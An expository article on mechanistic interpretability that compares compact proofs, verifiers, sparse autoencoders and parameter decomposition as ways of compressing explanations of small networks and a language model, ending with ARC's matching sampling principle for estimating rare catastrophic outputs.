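The length of a Max-of-K proof corresponds to the surprise of an explanation in ARC's accounting, and its looseness corresponds to the surprise that remains. The sub-cubic proof is about a sixteenth as long as the cubic one but leaves 30% of lists unproven instead of 5%, much as a less surprising explanation of the Boolean circuit leaves more bits unexplained. But length is measured in operations and looseness in percentages, which can't be added together, so neither proof is better overall.

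The comparison is also inexact, because a list on which the network hasn't been proven correct is not necessarily a surprising one. Someone who has read the sub-cubic proof shouldn't expect the network to fail on 30% of lists. ARC also describes the surprise of an explanation as the explanation's number of free parameters. Unexplained dimensionality is probably closer to this than proof length is, but it counts real numbers rather than bits.

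Gross told Filan that the proof he speaks of compressing is the record of running the network on every input. The figures for Max-of-K show that this is very different from compressing the network, which has about 8,300 weights, while even the sub-cubic proof takes two million operations, or about 250 per weight. The description "it outputs the largest number" is far shorter than either and is right on 99.92% of lists, but as Gross pointed out, it describes what the network does and not how. A crosscoder can be larger than the network and still shorten the proof if only a few of its features matter for each input.

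The cubic proof is compressed in the sense that it takes fewer steps to check than the brute-force proof, but its description is probably longer in bits. A program that runs the network on every list takes only a few lines, and together with the weights it can regenerate the whole brute-force record. The program for the cubic proof is longer because it has to sort the lists into cases and bound each one.

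In some proof systems, the checker can carry out calculations that are not written in the proof, so a short proof may take a very long time to check. Gross and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only systems in which checking time is proportional to the proof's length. For other systems, they would count the steps of the check instead. A compact proof is thus a compressed argument in the sense that it takes fewer steps to check, so its length measures computation rather than description length.

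## Networks that learn modular addition and group multiplication

Gross and others next tried to prove bounds for small networks that contain a block of nonlinear neurons (an MLP), which the Max-of-K networks lack. They chose modular addition and group multiplication, two tasks for which other researchers had already published interpretations that passed the usual tests.

### Addition as rotation

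Modular addition starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too. They found that the trained network represents each number as a rotation.

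On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network stores each turn as a cosine and a sine, so it can't add the angles directly. It uses the identity

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and a similar one for the sine. For 9 and 5, the right-hand side is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

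The right answer leads by only 0.13, and on a clock with 113 numbers it would lead by about 0.0015. The network gets a larger lead by using several clocks at once. Suppose the hand of another clock turns 150 degrees per hour instead of 30. On this clock 2 also scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. The network that adds modulo 113 uses five such frequencies, so its score for the answer *c* is approximately

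score(*c*) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where *a* and *b* are the inputs, *w*ₖ is the angle per step at frequency *k*, and αₖ is the weight of that frequency.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and ablations also supported it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores significantly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Keeping only those five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

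### What the formula left out

The formula describes what the MLP produces but not how. Each of the MLP's 512 neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. It isn't obvious how this could produce the right products of sines and cosines. Nanda and colleagues fitted quadratic polynomials in sines and cosines to the neurons' outputs, and the fit was close for 433 neurons. Replacing those neurons' outputs with the polynomials increased the loss by only 3%.

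Judged by ablation, this was a success. But checking that the polynomials fit requires running the MLP on every pair of numbers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, argue that this treats the MLP as a black box and amounts to a table of its outputs. The formula is short and predicts the scores well, but it doesn't make the proof for the MLP any shorter than brute force.

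### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues, who include Gross, studied a simpler transformer, which adds modulo 59 and always attends equally to both numbers. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had found in 2023 that such networks average the two points on the clock face and then double the angle, which they called the "pizza" algorithm. For 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies at an angle of 210 degrees, halfway between 150 and 270. Doubling that gives 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or 2 o'clock. The method works badly when the two numbers are opposite each other, like 9 and 3, or nearly so, because their midpoint is then at or near the centre and has no clear direction.

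Zhong's team had checked that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues explained how it does so with the identity

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where the integral runs from −π to π and *k* now stands for the angle per step. The first factor is a wave with its negative parts cut off. What remains is a series of humps, and these contain a weaker wave with twice the frequency. Multiplying by the second factor and integrating picks out this doubled wave, and the result is the score the network needs.

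The MLP has 512 neurons, divided among four frequencies, so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under the curve, one per neuron. Each rectangle's position is its neuron's shift φ, its height is the value of the curve there, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's weights. An MLP with infinitely many neurons could compute the integral exactly.

The weights fit this interpretation well. The identity requires the shift in a neuron's output weights to be twice the shift in its input weights. For one frequency, a straight line fitted to the measured shifts had an *R*² above 0.99. The shifts were also spread roughly evenly around the circle, as they must be for the rectangles to cover the whole curve.

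The interpretation also gives a bound on the total error. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so at a distance *d* from the point where a neuron samples it, the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most 2*d*. The bound adds up the largest possible error of each rectangle. The researchers add a further term because the output shifts are not exactly twice the input shifts. The limit on the slope is the same for every *a*, *b* and *c*, so one calculation covers every input.

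Computing the bound takes considerably less time than brute force, even for this small network. Brute force has to go through the MLP's roughly 131,000 weights once for each of the 59² = 3,481 pairs, while the time to compute the bound grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

| Frequency | Actual error | Proven limit on the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
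| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The errors in the table are fractions of the integral's average size, so an explanation that put the integral at zero would have an error of 1. All four limits are below 1, as Yip and colleagues required of a meaningful bound, but the limits are more than ten times the actual errors. The curve is above a rectangle on one side and below it on the other, so the errors largely cancel, but the bound adds them as if they all had the same sign. Yip and colleagues say they don't fully understand the network's numerical integration and know of no efficient way to account for the cancellation.

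They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the interpretation requires. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the actual errors were small for 82% of the frequencies. For those frequencies, the median bound was a little under half the bound that the zero explanation would give.

None of this proves that the networks add correctly. The bound limits the error of the integral at each frequency, and only for the part of ReLU that does the doubling. The paper leaves a complete bound on the final scores for future work.

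An ordinary regression also revealed something about the algorithm that the bound did not. If these networks used only the pizza algorithm, their scores would shrink when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite. A formula with this shrinkage fitted the scores with an *R*² of 0.86, while the formula without it, which Nanda and colleagues had found for their own network, reached 0.98. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker frequency in most neurons, at twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to −cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)) cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which supports the right answer most strongly when *a* and *b* are opposite and the pizza algorithm is weakest.

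### Two interpretations of group multiplication

Modular addition is a special case of group multiplication. A group is a set of operations, such as rotations, that one can combine and undo. The main example here is S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, *x* and *y*, and must output the rearrangement *xy* that combines them. There are 120² = 14,400 possible inputs. Unlike in addition, the order of *x* and *y* usually matters.

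In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks solve this task with matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two operations. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for *x* and *y* and multiplies them. It then scores each possible answer *z* by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes *z* and taking the trace, which is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. For the standard representation of S₅, which matters most here, the trace is the number of objects that a rearrangement leaves in place, minus one. The right *z* scores 4 because undoing it after *xy* leaves all five objects in place, while a wrong *z* leaves at most three in place and scores at most 2.

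In the main network, the traces from two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Using only this part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%, and ablating the rest of the variance did no harm.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up but came to different conclusions. In their account, the network works by elimination. Each neuron is associated with a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the second object to the fourth place. When *xy* belongs to the neuron's coset, the neuron's two inputs cancel and it stays inactive. Otherwise, the neuron can fire and favour the answers outside the coset. There are 25 cosets of the form "object *i* goes to place *j*", and the right answer belongs to five of them, whose neurons stay inactive.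 Every wrong answer belongs to at least two of the other 20, so the network can rule it out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use disagreements of this kind to argue that the field needs a standard for explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons work together.

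Their own interpretation uses what they call a ρ-set, where ρ stands for a representation. A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices only swap around. For the standard representation of S₅, it consists of five evenly spaced vectors, which point to the corners of the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair (*b*, *b*′) of these vectors, or 25 in all. Together these neurons compute

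score(*z*) = −Σ *b*ᵀρ(*x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹)*b*′ · ReLU[*a*ᵀ(*b* − *b*′)],

where the sum runs over all pairs and *a* is a vector that all the neurons share. The inputs appear only in *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, which is the operation that changes nothing exactly when *z* = *xy*. Every input therefore produces the same 120 scores in a different order, and the right answer always leads by the same amount.

The new interpretation also explains the older observation that, of the two four-dimensional representations of S₅, networks learn the standard one much more often. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them.

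### From interpretations to verifiers

Wu and colleagues turned the coset and ρ-set interpretations into verifiers. These are programs like those behind the Max-of-K proofs, except that they take an interpretation as input along with the weights. The bound a verifier returns must be valid even if the interpretation is wrong, so a bad interpretation can only weaken it.

Both verifiers build an idealised network that follows the interpretation exactly. They calculate how far the right answer leads in this network and bound how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must get that input right. The ρ-set verifier can check the idealised network with a single run, because the lead is the same for every input. The coset interpretation doesn't determine the weights as fully, so its verifier has to assume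 the worst case for the parts left undetermined.

The 100 networks the researchers trained on S₅ averaged 100% accuracy, but the coset verifier proved nothing about any of them. The right answer scored highest in its idealised networks, but the margin was much smaller than the possible difference between those networks and the real ones. The coset account doesn't mention a bias term, but the verifier did no better on networks trained without one. Wu and colleagues describe no separate verifier for the matrix account of Chughtai and colleagues. That account doesn't explain how the ReLU neurons multiply the matrices, so it has the same gap as the first account of modular addition.

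The ρ-set verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds that brute force took. The saving should increase for larger groups, because the verifier's time grows with the square of the group's size, while brute force's time grows with the cube. These times don't include the automated search for an interpretation, which the researchers ran several times for each network. They kept the interpretation with the best bound, which is legitimate because every bound is valid.

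Most of the other networks got a bound of 0%. The researchers inspected these and found that many deviated from the interpretation. In some, the neurons didn't share the same vector *a*, and in others some of the pairs were missing. In total, 45 networks deviated in one of these ways. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%, compared with 50.4% for all 100, so the average for the deviating networks was practically 0%. This match between deviations and low bounds is partly to be expected, because the verifier checks some of the same conditions. The interpretation also fits the networks for some other groups much less well than those for S₅. For A₅, which consists of half of the rearrangements in S₅, 78% of the networks deviated from it.

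### What a failed bound shows

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by intervening on their networks. They swapped the two inputs' weights, reversed signs, replaced ReLU with the absolute value and added noise, and the results were consistent with their account. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only cosets are single numbers and the whole group, so the coset account can't be true of these networks. The interventions nevertheless had the same effects. For example, reversing the sign of one input's weights reduced accuracy to 0% in both studies, while reversing the signs of both inputs' weights left it nearly unchanged.

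The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it, because networks with a different algorithm pass them too. Failing to get a bound near 100% wouldn't refute an interpretation, but getting one in much less time than brute force is strong evidence that the interpretation isn't seriously wrong, unless the proof succeeds for unrelated reasons. Such a coincidence is unlikely here, since the single run is enough only if the idealised network has the symmetry that the ρ-set account describes.

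A bound of 0%, however, doesn't refute an interpretation. Wu and colleagues prove that any neuron that fits the ρ-set account must give the same value throughout each coset. So what Stander and colleagues observed about single neurons is true, at least approximately, of the 45 networks with a proven accuracy of at least 95%, yet the coset verifier gave a bound of 0% for all of them. The coset account was incomplete, and Wu and colleagues add that their verifier may have given lower bounds than necessary, since there is no formal rule for turning an informal explanation into a proof.

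The researchers discovered that they didn't understand nearly half of the 100 networks when they tried to prove bounds and failed. The two earlier accounts hadn't suggested that the networks differ in how they combine their neurons, because all 100 have the properties those accounts describe. But a failure could mean either an incomplete interpretation or an inefficient proof, and the researchers could tell which only by inspecting the weights. About ten networks had a bound below 95% even though inspection had found nothing wrong with them.

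The ρ-set interpretation gave better bounds than the coset interpretation, but it is longer. For each neuron, it lists a representation, vectors and a numerical coefficient, while the coset interpretation lists only a type of coset and one rearrangement. Someone who counted only the bits of the interpretation would therefore prefer the coset account. The ρ-set account would probably give the shorter total description under MDL, at least for the networks that follow it, because it leaves much less of the weights to describe. But Wu and colleagues measured running time and accuracy rather than bits.

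## Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition judged by description length

Researchers worked out the algorithms that networks use for modular addition and group multiplication themselves, then measured how good their accounts were. Others use a training procedure to search for a short description, so they don't have to guess the algorithm in advance.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has probably taken this further than any other work on the weights of a whole language model. It splits the weight matrices of a model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 parts that add up to almost exactly the original matrices. Each part is a rank-one table, like the one that approximates the attention scores in the Max-of-K networks. One part, for example, is active on "and", "or", "but" and "&". On average, only 205 parts matter for any one token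 (a word or a piece of a word). With only those parts switched on, the average surprise of the next token in new text rises from 3.9 bits to 4.2, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

This shortens the description of what the model does on each token, but not the description of the model. A rank-one table in this model takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix. The 205 parts therefore take between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the 28 million in the matrices. All 10,000 parts take between 15 and 38 million, so the full list is about as long as the matrices.

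Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, describe a newer method that works on Qwen-3-8B, a much larger language model. They tie each part of the weights to features in the model's activations because they think the weights could otherwise be decomposed in more than one way. Such features come from sparse autoencoders, an older method.

### Activations as sums of features

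Activations are the numbers a network computes between its layers. The small version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 has 768 of them per token at each layer. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as text in French. A layer can represent more features than it has activations per token, as long as only a few features are active at once. Researchers call this superposition.

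A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies *x* by a matrix, adds constants and replaces negative results with 0:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ).

The list *z* has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, and most entries are 0. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's vector by its entry in *z* and adds up the results:

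*x̂* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d.

Training then minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*z*ᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. Researchers usually measure sparsity by *L*₀, the number of nonzero entries in *z*.

Sparsity is a poor measure of simplicity because a larger dictionary can always reduce *L*₀. If two features are sometimes active together, one can add a third vector equal to their sum and use it in place of both. In the extreme case, the dictionary contains every activation vector in the data, so each vector needs only one feature and the error is zero. Like the full table of the ten-bit network, this dictionary is exact but reveals little structure.

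### Counting the bits of an activation

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing between autoencoders by the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone who has the dictionary. If the dictionary has *D* features and each active value takes *B* bits, the cost for one token is at most about

*L*₀(*B* + log₂ *D*).

The log₂ *D* bits specify which feature is active, so a larger dictionary makes every active feature more expensive.

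Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this to a published autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on average. Each active feature takes 7 bits for its value and 14.6 bits to identify it, so a token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. The extreme dictionary has an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so identifying one entry takes 1,999 bits. They give its total as 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999, but their formula adds 7 and 1,999, which gives 2,006.

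The ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest code after this correction, but its advantage over the extreme dictionary is much smaller. It also reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes are exact. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair.

The formula leaves out the dictionary's length because the dictionary is sent only once. This is reasonable if the dictionary doesn't grow with the data. But if the data contain a billion activation vectors and the dictionary has an entry for each, picking an entry takes 30 bits and the formula gives only 37 bits per vector, far fewer than 1,405. Each entry takes 5,376 bits to send and is used once, so the true length is about 5,400 bits per vector. For the ordinary dictionary, the same correction adds about 0.13 bits per vector. The formula must therefore include the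 dictionary's length to rule out memorisation of a finite data set.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They compared only autoencoders with the same error on test images, and rounded each active value to about five bits. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest code, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Larger dictionaries had features that looked like whole digits, while smaller ones had small fragments or dense patterns covering much of the image.

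The strokes are a sensible way to describe digits. But the researchers trained these autoencoders on the images themselves, so there was no other network whose parts the features could match. The experiment shows that choosing the shortest code can reveal reusable structure in data, but it doesn't test whether the same rule finds the structure a network uses.

### Feature splitting

In language models, larger dictionaries tend to replace a broad feature with narrower ones, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. This is called feature splitting. Some splits draw a useful distinction, but others only use up dictionary space.

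Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse the simplest case, with two features A and B that are each either present or absent. An autoencoder can store A and B and add them when both are present. Or it can store three features that never occur together: "A only", "B only" and "both". The second option always has a lower *L*₀. To compare their lengths, one can use the fact that a feature present with probability *p* takes on average

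*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits to report.

Suppose A and B are each present 10% of the time. If they are independent, both are present 1% of the time. If they are strongly correlated, both might be present 8% of the time.

| Both present | Active features: A and B stored | Active features: three stored | Bits: A and B stored | Bits: three stored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
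| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Counting bits therefore favours splitting only when the two features occur together often. Counting active features favours it in both cases.

This result depends on reporting each feature separately. A single code for all four combinations of A and B takes 0.938 bits when the features are independent and 0.680 bits when they are correlated, whichever features the dictionary contains, because the two sets of features carry the same information. With that code, the description lengths with and without splitting differ only by the length of the dictionary.

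Ayonrinde and colleagues code features separately because they require independent additivity, which means that someone can understand each feature on its own and then combine the results. People can't keep track of every possible combination of thousands of features. This is a good reason to want separate features, but it is based on the limits of human readers, and a network could easily compute with two features jointly.

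A less sparse description can also be shorter under a different code. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those mention a bird. An ordinary autoencoder could use the features "bird" and "other animal", which takes 2*H*(0.25) = 1.62 bits, with 0.5 features active on average. A hierarchical code first encodes whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This takes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits, although 0.75 features are active on average. Ayonrinde and colleagues see this as an advantage of counting bits, since it could lead to autoencoders that arrange related features in trees. It also means that the best dictionary depends on which codes are allowed, much as Goodman's comparisons depended on the choice of predicates.

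### Splitting the weights

Activations depend on the data as well as the weights, and a list of active features doesn't show how the network computed them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore proposed splitting the weights directly in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). If a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, they expect a single part of the weights, which can span all those layers, to hold it. Removing that part should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

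Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the parts to have three properties:

- The parts add up to the network's weights. Braun and colleagues call this faithfulness, and train for it by minimising the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the parts.
- Few parts are needed on any one input. The method estimates how much each part affects the output, keeps only the parts with the largest effects, and trains those to reproduce the original output.
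- Each part is simple, meaning that it spans few layers and consists of few rank-one tables. A penalty on the singular values of the parts encourages this.

Together, these requirements are meant to approximate the shortest description of what the network uses on an average input. Parts can add up to the weights without being faithful in the usual sense, because anyone can choose arbitrary numbers as one part and call the remainder another. The other two requirements therefore have to pick out the right parts.

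Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy models where they had good candidates for the right parts. One model compresses its inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each input has its own column of weights, so each column should become a part. With 5 inputs and 2 dimensions, the directions of the parts matched the columns with a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. With 40 inputs and 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996. The parts were only about 89% of the right length in the smaller version and 94% in the larger. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could find at most 2 parts in the smaller version and 10 in the larger.

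The second toy model computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron has to contribute to several functions. The method found a part for each function. The researchers then removed half of the parts at random. The output usually changed little as long as the parts for the active inputs were kept, but it changed a lot when those parts were removed. Some parts also helped compute a second function, though, so removing them caused errors even when the input for their main function was inactive. This happened more often in the third toy model, which spreads the same task over two layers.

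*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept the same three aims but changed how the method decides which parts an input needs. The older method estimated each part's effect from gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes. The newer method trains a separate function to predict which parts can be removed, then checks the predictions by removing random amounts of those parts. It also uses only rank-one parts, which take much less memory. According to the paper, the newer method works on somewhat larger models, depends less on exact training settings, avoids the shrinkage and recovers the known parts of toy models more accurately.

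Random removal still missed serious faults. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful combination of supposedly unneeded parts to remove, they found combinations that made the reconstruction worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore uses an optimiser to look for such combinations throughout training and trains the parts to withstand them.

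### Whether the shortest code finds the network's parts

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that would meet the older requirements and still be worthless. For each input *x* in the data, it includes a small, invented set of weights that produces the right output on *x*, and labels this set as the only part needed there. It then adds a leftover part, labelled as never needed, so that all the parts sum to the network's weights. Each input needs only one simple part to get the right output, but the parts have nothing to do with how the network works.

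A decomposition with a separate part for each input is like the dictionary with one entry per activation, but made of weights instead of activations. Counting the length of all the parts would rule it out when there are enough inputs, but the training procedure doesn't count that length. Instead, it requires that any combination of the supposedly unneeded parts can be present or absent without ruining the output, and leaving in the parts invented for other inputs would ruin it. In practice, then, a test of how the network behaves under intervention rules out this lookup table.

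The same requirement seems to prevent feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with room for between half and four times as many parts, it used 6,500 to 7,000 parts each time. They also tested transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. When they enlarged a transcoder's dictionary from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, 57% of the features in the smaller dictionary had more than one close match in the larger one. The corresponding figure for their parts was 2.7%.

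The parts can differ between runs even when their number is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each part with the most similar part from another run. The average cosine similarity between the matched rank-one tables was only 0.28. For the directions the parts read from and write to, it was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations, were more consistent, at 0.81 for the type that treats each layer separately.

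So even the same method, applied to the same model, doesn't reliably find the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that networks can implement the same behaviour in many ways, and that there may be many equally good ways to divide one network into parts. They consider agreement between runs desirable but less important than faithfulness. This position is reasonable, but it means a short description can't establish that its parts are *the* mechanisms of the network.

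The result also depends on how one counts description length. A rank-one table can contain two unrelated mechanisms that are never needed at the same time. Splitting it in two doesn't reduce the average number of parts in use, so Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty that grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often the network uses a part. One part that the network needs half the time is then penalized more than two parts that it needs a quarter of the time each. They argue that frequently used parts have to be stored more precisely, which takes more bits, but they chose the formula largely by trial and error. If the penalty is too weak, the method tends to find fewer parts, and those parts mix several roles.

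The choice matters just as much when they group rank-one parts into larger mechanisms. Suppose there are *k* groups, group *i* is needed *s*ᵢ times and contains *r*ᵢ rank-one parts. The cost to minimise is

Σ *s*ᵢ(log₂ *k* + α*r*ᵢ).

Identifying a group takes log₂ *k* bits, and α sets the price of describing each rank-one part in it. Merging groups makes identification cheaper but means describing parts that an input may not need. For two parts that are needed equally often, let *c* be the share of those occasions on which both are needed. When *k* is large, merging them saves bits if

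α < (*c* / (1 − *c*)) × (log₂ *k*) / 2.

With 10,000 groups and α = 10, two parts belong together if *c* is 80%, which makes the right-hand side about 27, but not if *c* is 50%, which makes it about 6.6. With α = 5, they belong together in both cases. The network is the same throughout, so the minimum description length rule determines what counts as one mechanism only after someone has chosen α. Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because the individual parts were already fairly easy to interpret.

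They also concede a more basic problem. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, including how parts interact in the nonlinear steps, but their method shortens the description of the weights that matter on an input. They call this a proxy and say that nobody has a principled measure of how simple a part's computation is.

### Interventions and new inputs

A short description that is faithful should remain accurate when someone changes the network or runs it on new inputs. One of the best tests of this in the language model uses the text "< u , v", after which the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 55%. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of parts that preserves this prediction, and found a set of 14 that works when all the other parts are removed but fails completely when the others remain partly present in the most harmful combination. For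 a similar prediction, the closing bracket after "< u", the set they trained to withstand such combinations contained 162 parts.

The 14 parts are not arbitrary, since removing just two of them from the full model lowers the probability of the bracket from 55% to 5%. But they give a very incomplete account of the computation, and the longer explanation holds up under more interventions, so brevity and faithfulness clearly conflict here. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubted that transformers are sparse enough to have short and complete explanations, but thought small transformers might have them.

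Parameter decomposition does better in a comparison with transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced every MLP in the model with a transcoder. In one set-up, each transcoder received the original model's activations, and in a second, it received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained in the first set-up could increase the loss by as little as 0.18 there, but they increased it by about 2.9 to 3.5 in the second. Those trained in the second set-up did badly in the first. The parts of the weights found by parameter decomposition increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in either set-up, and also when the researchers replaced only one layer at a time.

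The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, so their accuracy didn't carry over to a different intervention. This is good evidence that parts made from the model's own weights generalise better across these interventions, but weaker evidence for compression, because the two methods differ in more than description length. During training, parameter decomposition has to reproduce the weights and withstand partial removals, and transcoders don't have to do either. The best transcoders were also more accurate than the parts when the test matched the transcoders' training.

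On new text, shorter descriptions were slightly less accurate. Keeping every part with any importance gave a loss of 2.94, while keeping only those with an importance above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, gave 3.02. Omitting parts is expected to reduce accuracy somewhat. To show that compression improves faithfulness, someone would have to take decompositions of different lengths that are equally accurate on the original data and compare them on new interventions or a different kind of text. Ayonrinde and colleagues held accuracy constant in their MNIST experiment, but judged the results by what the features looked like.

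Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by changing what one part writes. The part is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", and they changed it so that the model would predict the "o" of a surprised face. The edit worked, which shows that they understood the part well enough to predict what changing it would do. For comparison, they used a standard method called LoRA to train small adjustments to the same matrix. With 947 examples, LoRA balanced making the change and leaving other predictions alone better than the edit did. With 10 examples, it did better than the edit on nearby text but worse on text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say they chose the task because a few parts seemed to deal only with emoticons.

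An optimiser that searches long enough can also still find combinations of parts that the method labels as unimportant but that completely change the model's output. The change in the model's predictions was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete resistance would be too strict. Each inactive part may contribute a little noise that normally cancels out, but an optimiser can choose which parts to remove so that the noise adds up, as in the worst-case bounds for the Max-of-K networks. They suggest requiring only enough resistance for the interventions and inputs people care about. They accept that a description omitting the inactive parts is then only mostly faithful, because it is much shorter and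 keeps its predictive power in almost all the cases that matter. They therefore use prediction to decide how much compression is acceptable.

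## Small recurrent networks whose explanations compete with random sampling

ARC now goes further than Bushnaq and colleagues and judges the explanation itself by one prediction. In *AlgZoo*, a post about a collection of tiny networks, ARC proposes that an explanation of a network trained to reduce some loss amounts to a mechanistic estimate of that loss, deduced from the network's structure rather than from sampled runs. To judge whether it fully understands a network, ARC scores the estimate with surprise accounting, the method from the Boolean circuit. For practical purposes, ARC just compares the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation.

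ARC cares about averages because it worries about rare disasters. Suppose a detector reads each output of an AI system and returns 1 if the output would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. If we treat the system and the detector as one network, its average output is the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose also that the detector returns 1 only when three conditions hold at once, and that each holds one time in a million. Someone who can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent can multiply their probabilities and get 10^−18. ARC points out that sampling would need about 10^18 runs to estimate this number directly, but only about three million to estimate the three separate probabilities.

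### The matching sampling principle

Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so a smaller ε means more runs and a smaller error.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well. For every network design there should be an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ there should be an explanation π, such that for every ε:

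- The explanation is not much longer than the list of weights: |π| ≤ O(|θ|), where O allows a constant factor.
- The estimator takes no longer than sampling, again up to a constant factor: its running time is O(T/ε²), where T is the time for one run of the network.
- The estimator is at least as accurate as sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² E_c[v(c)].
- The estimator is mechanistic.

In the third condition, *c* is the part of the input that ARC calls the context. For a given context, μ(*c*) and v(*c*) are the mean and variance of the network's output over the rest of the input. E_c is the average over random contexts.

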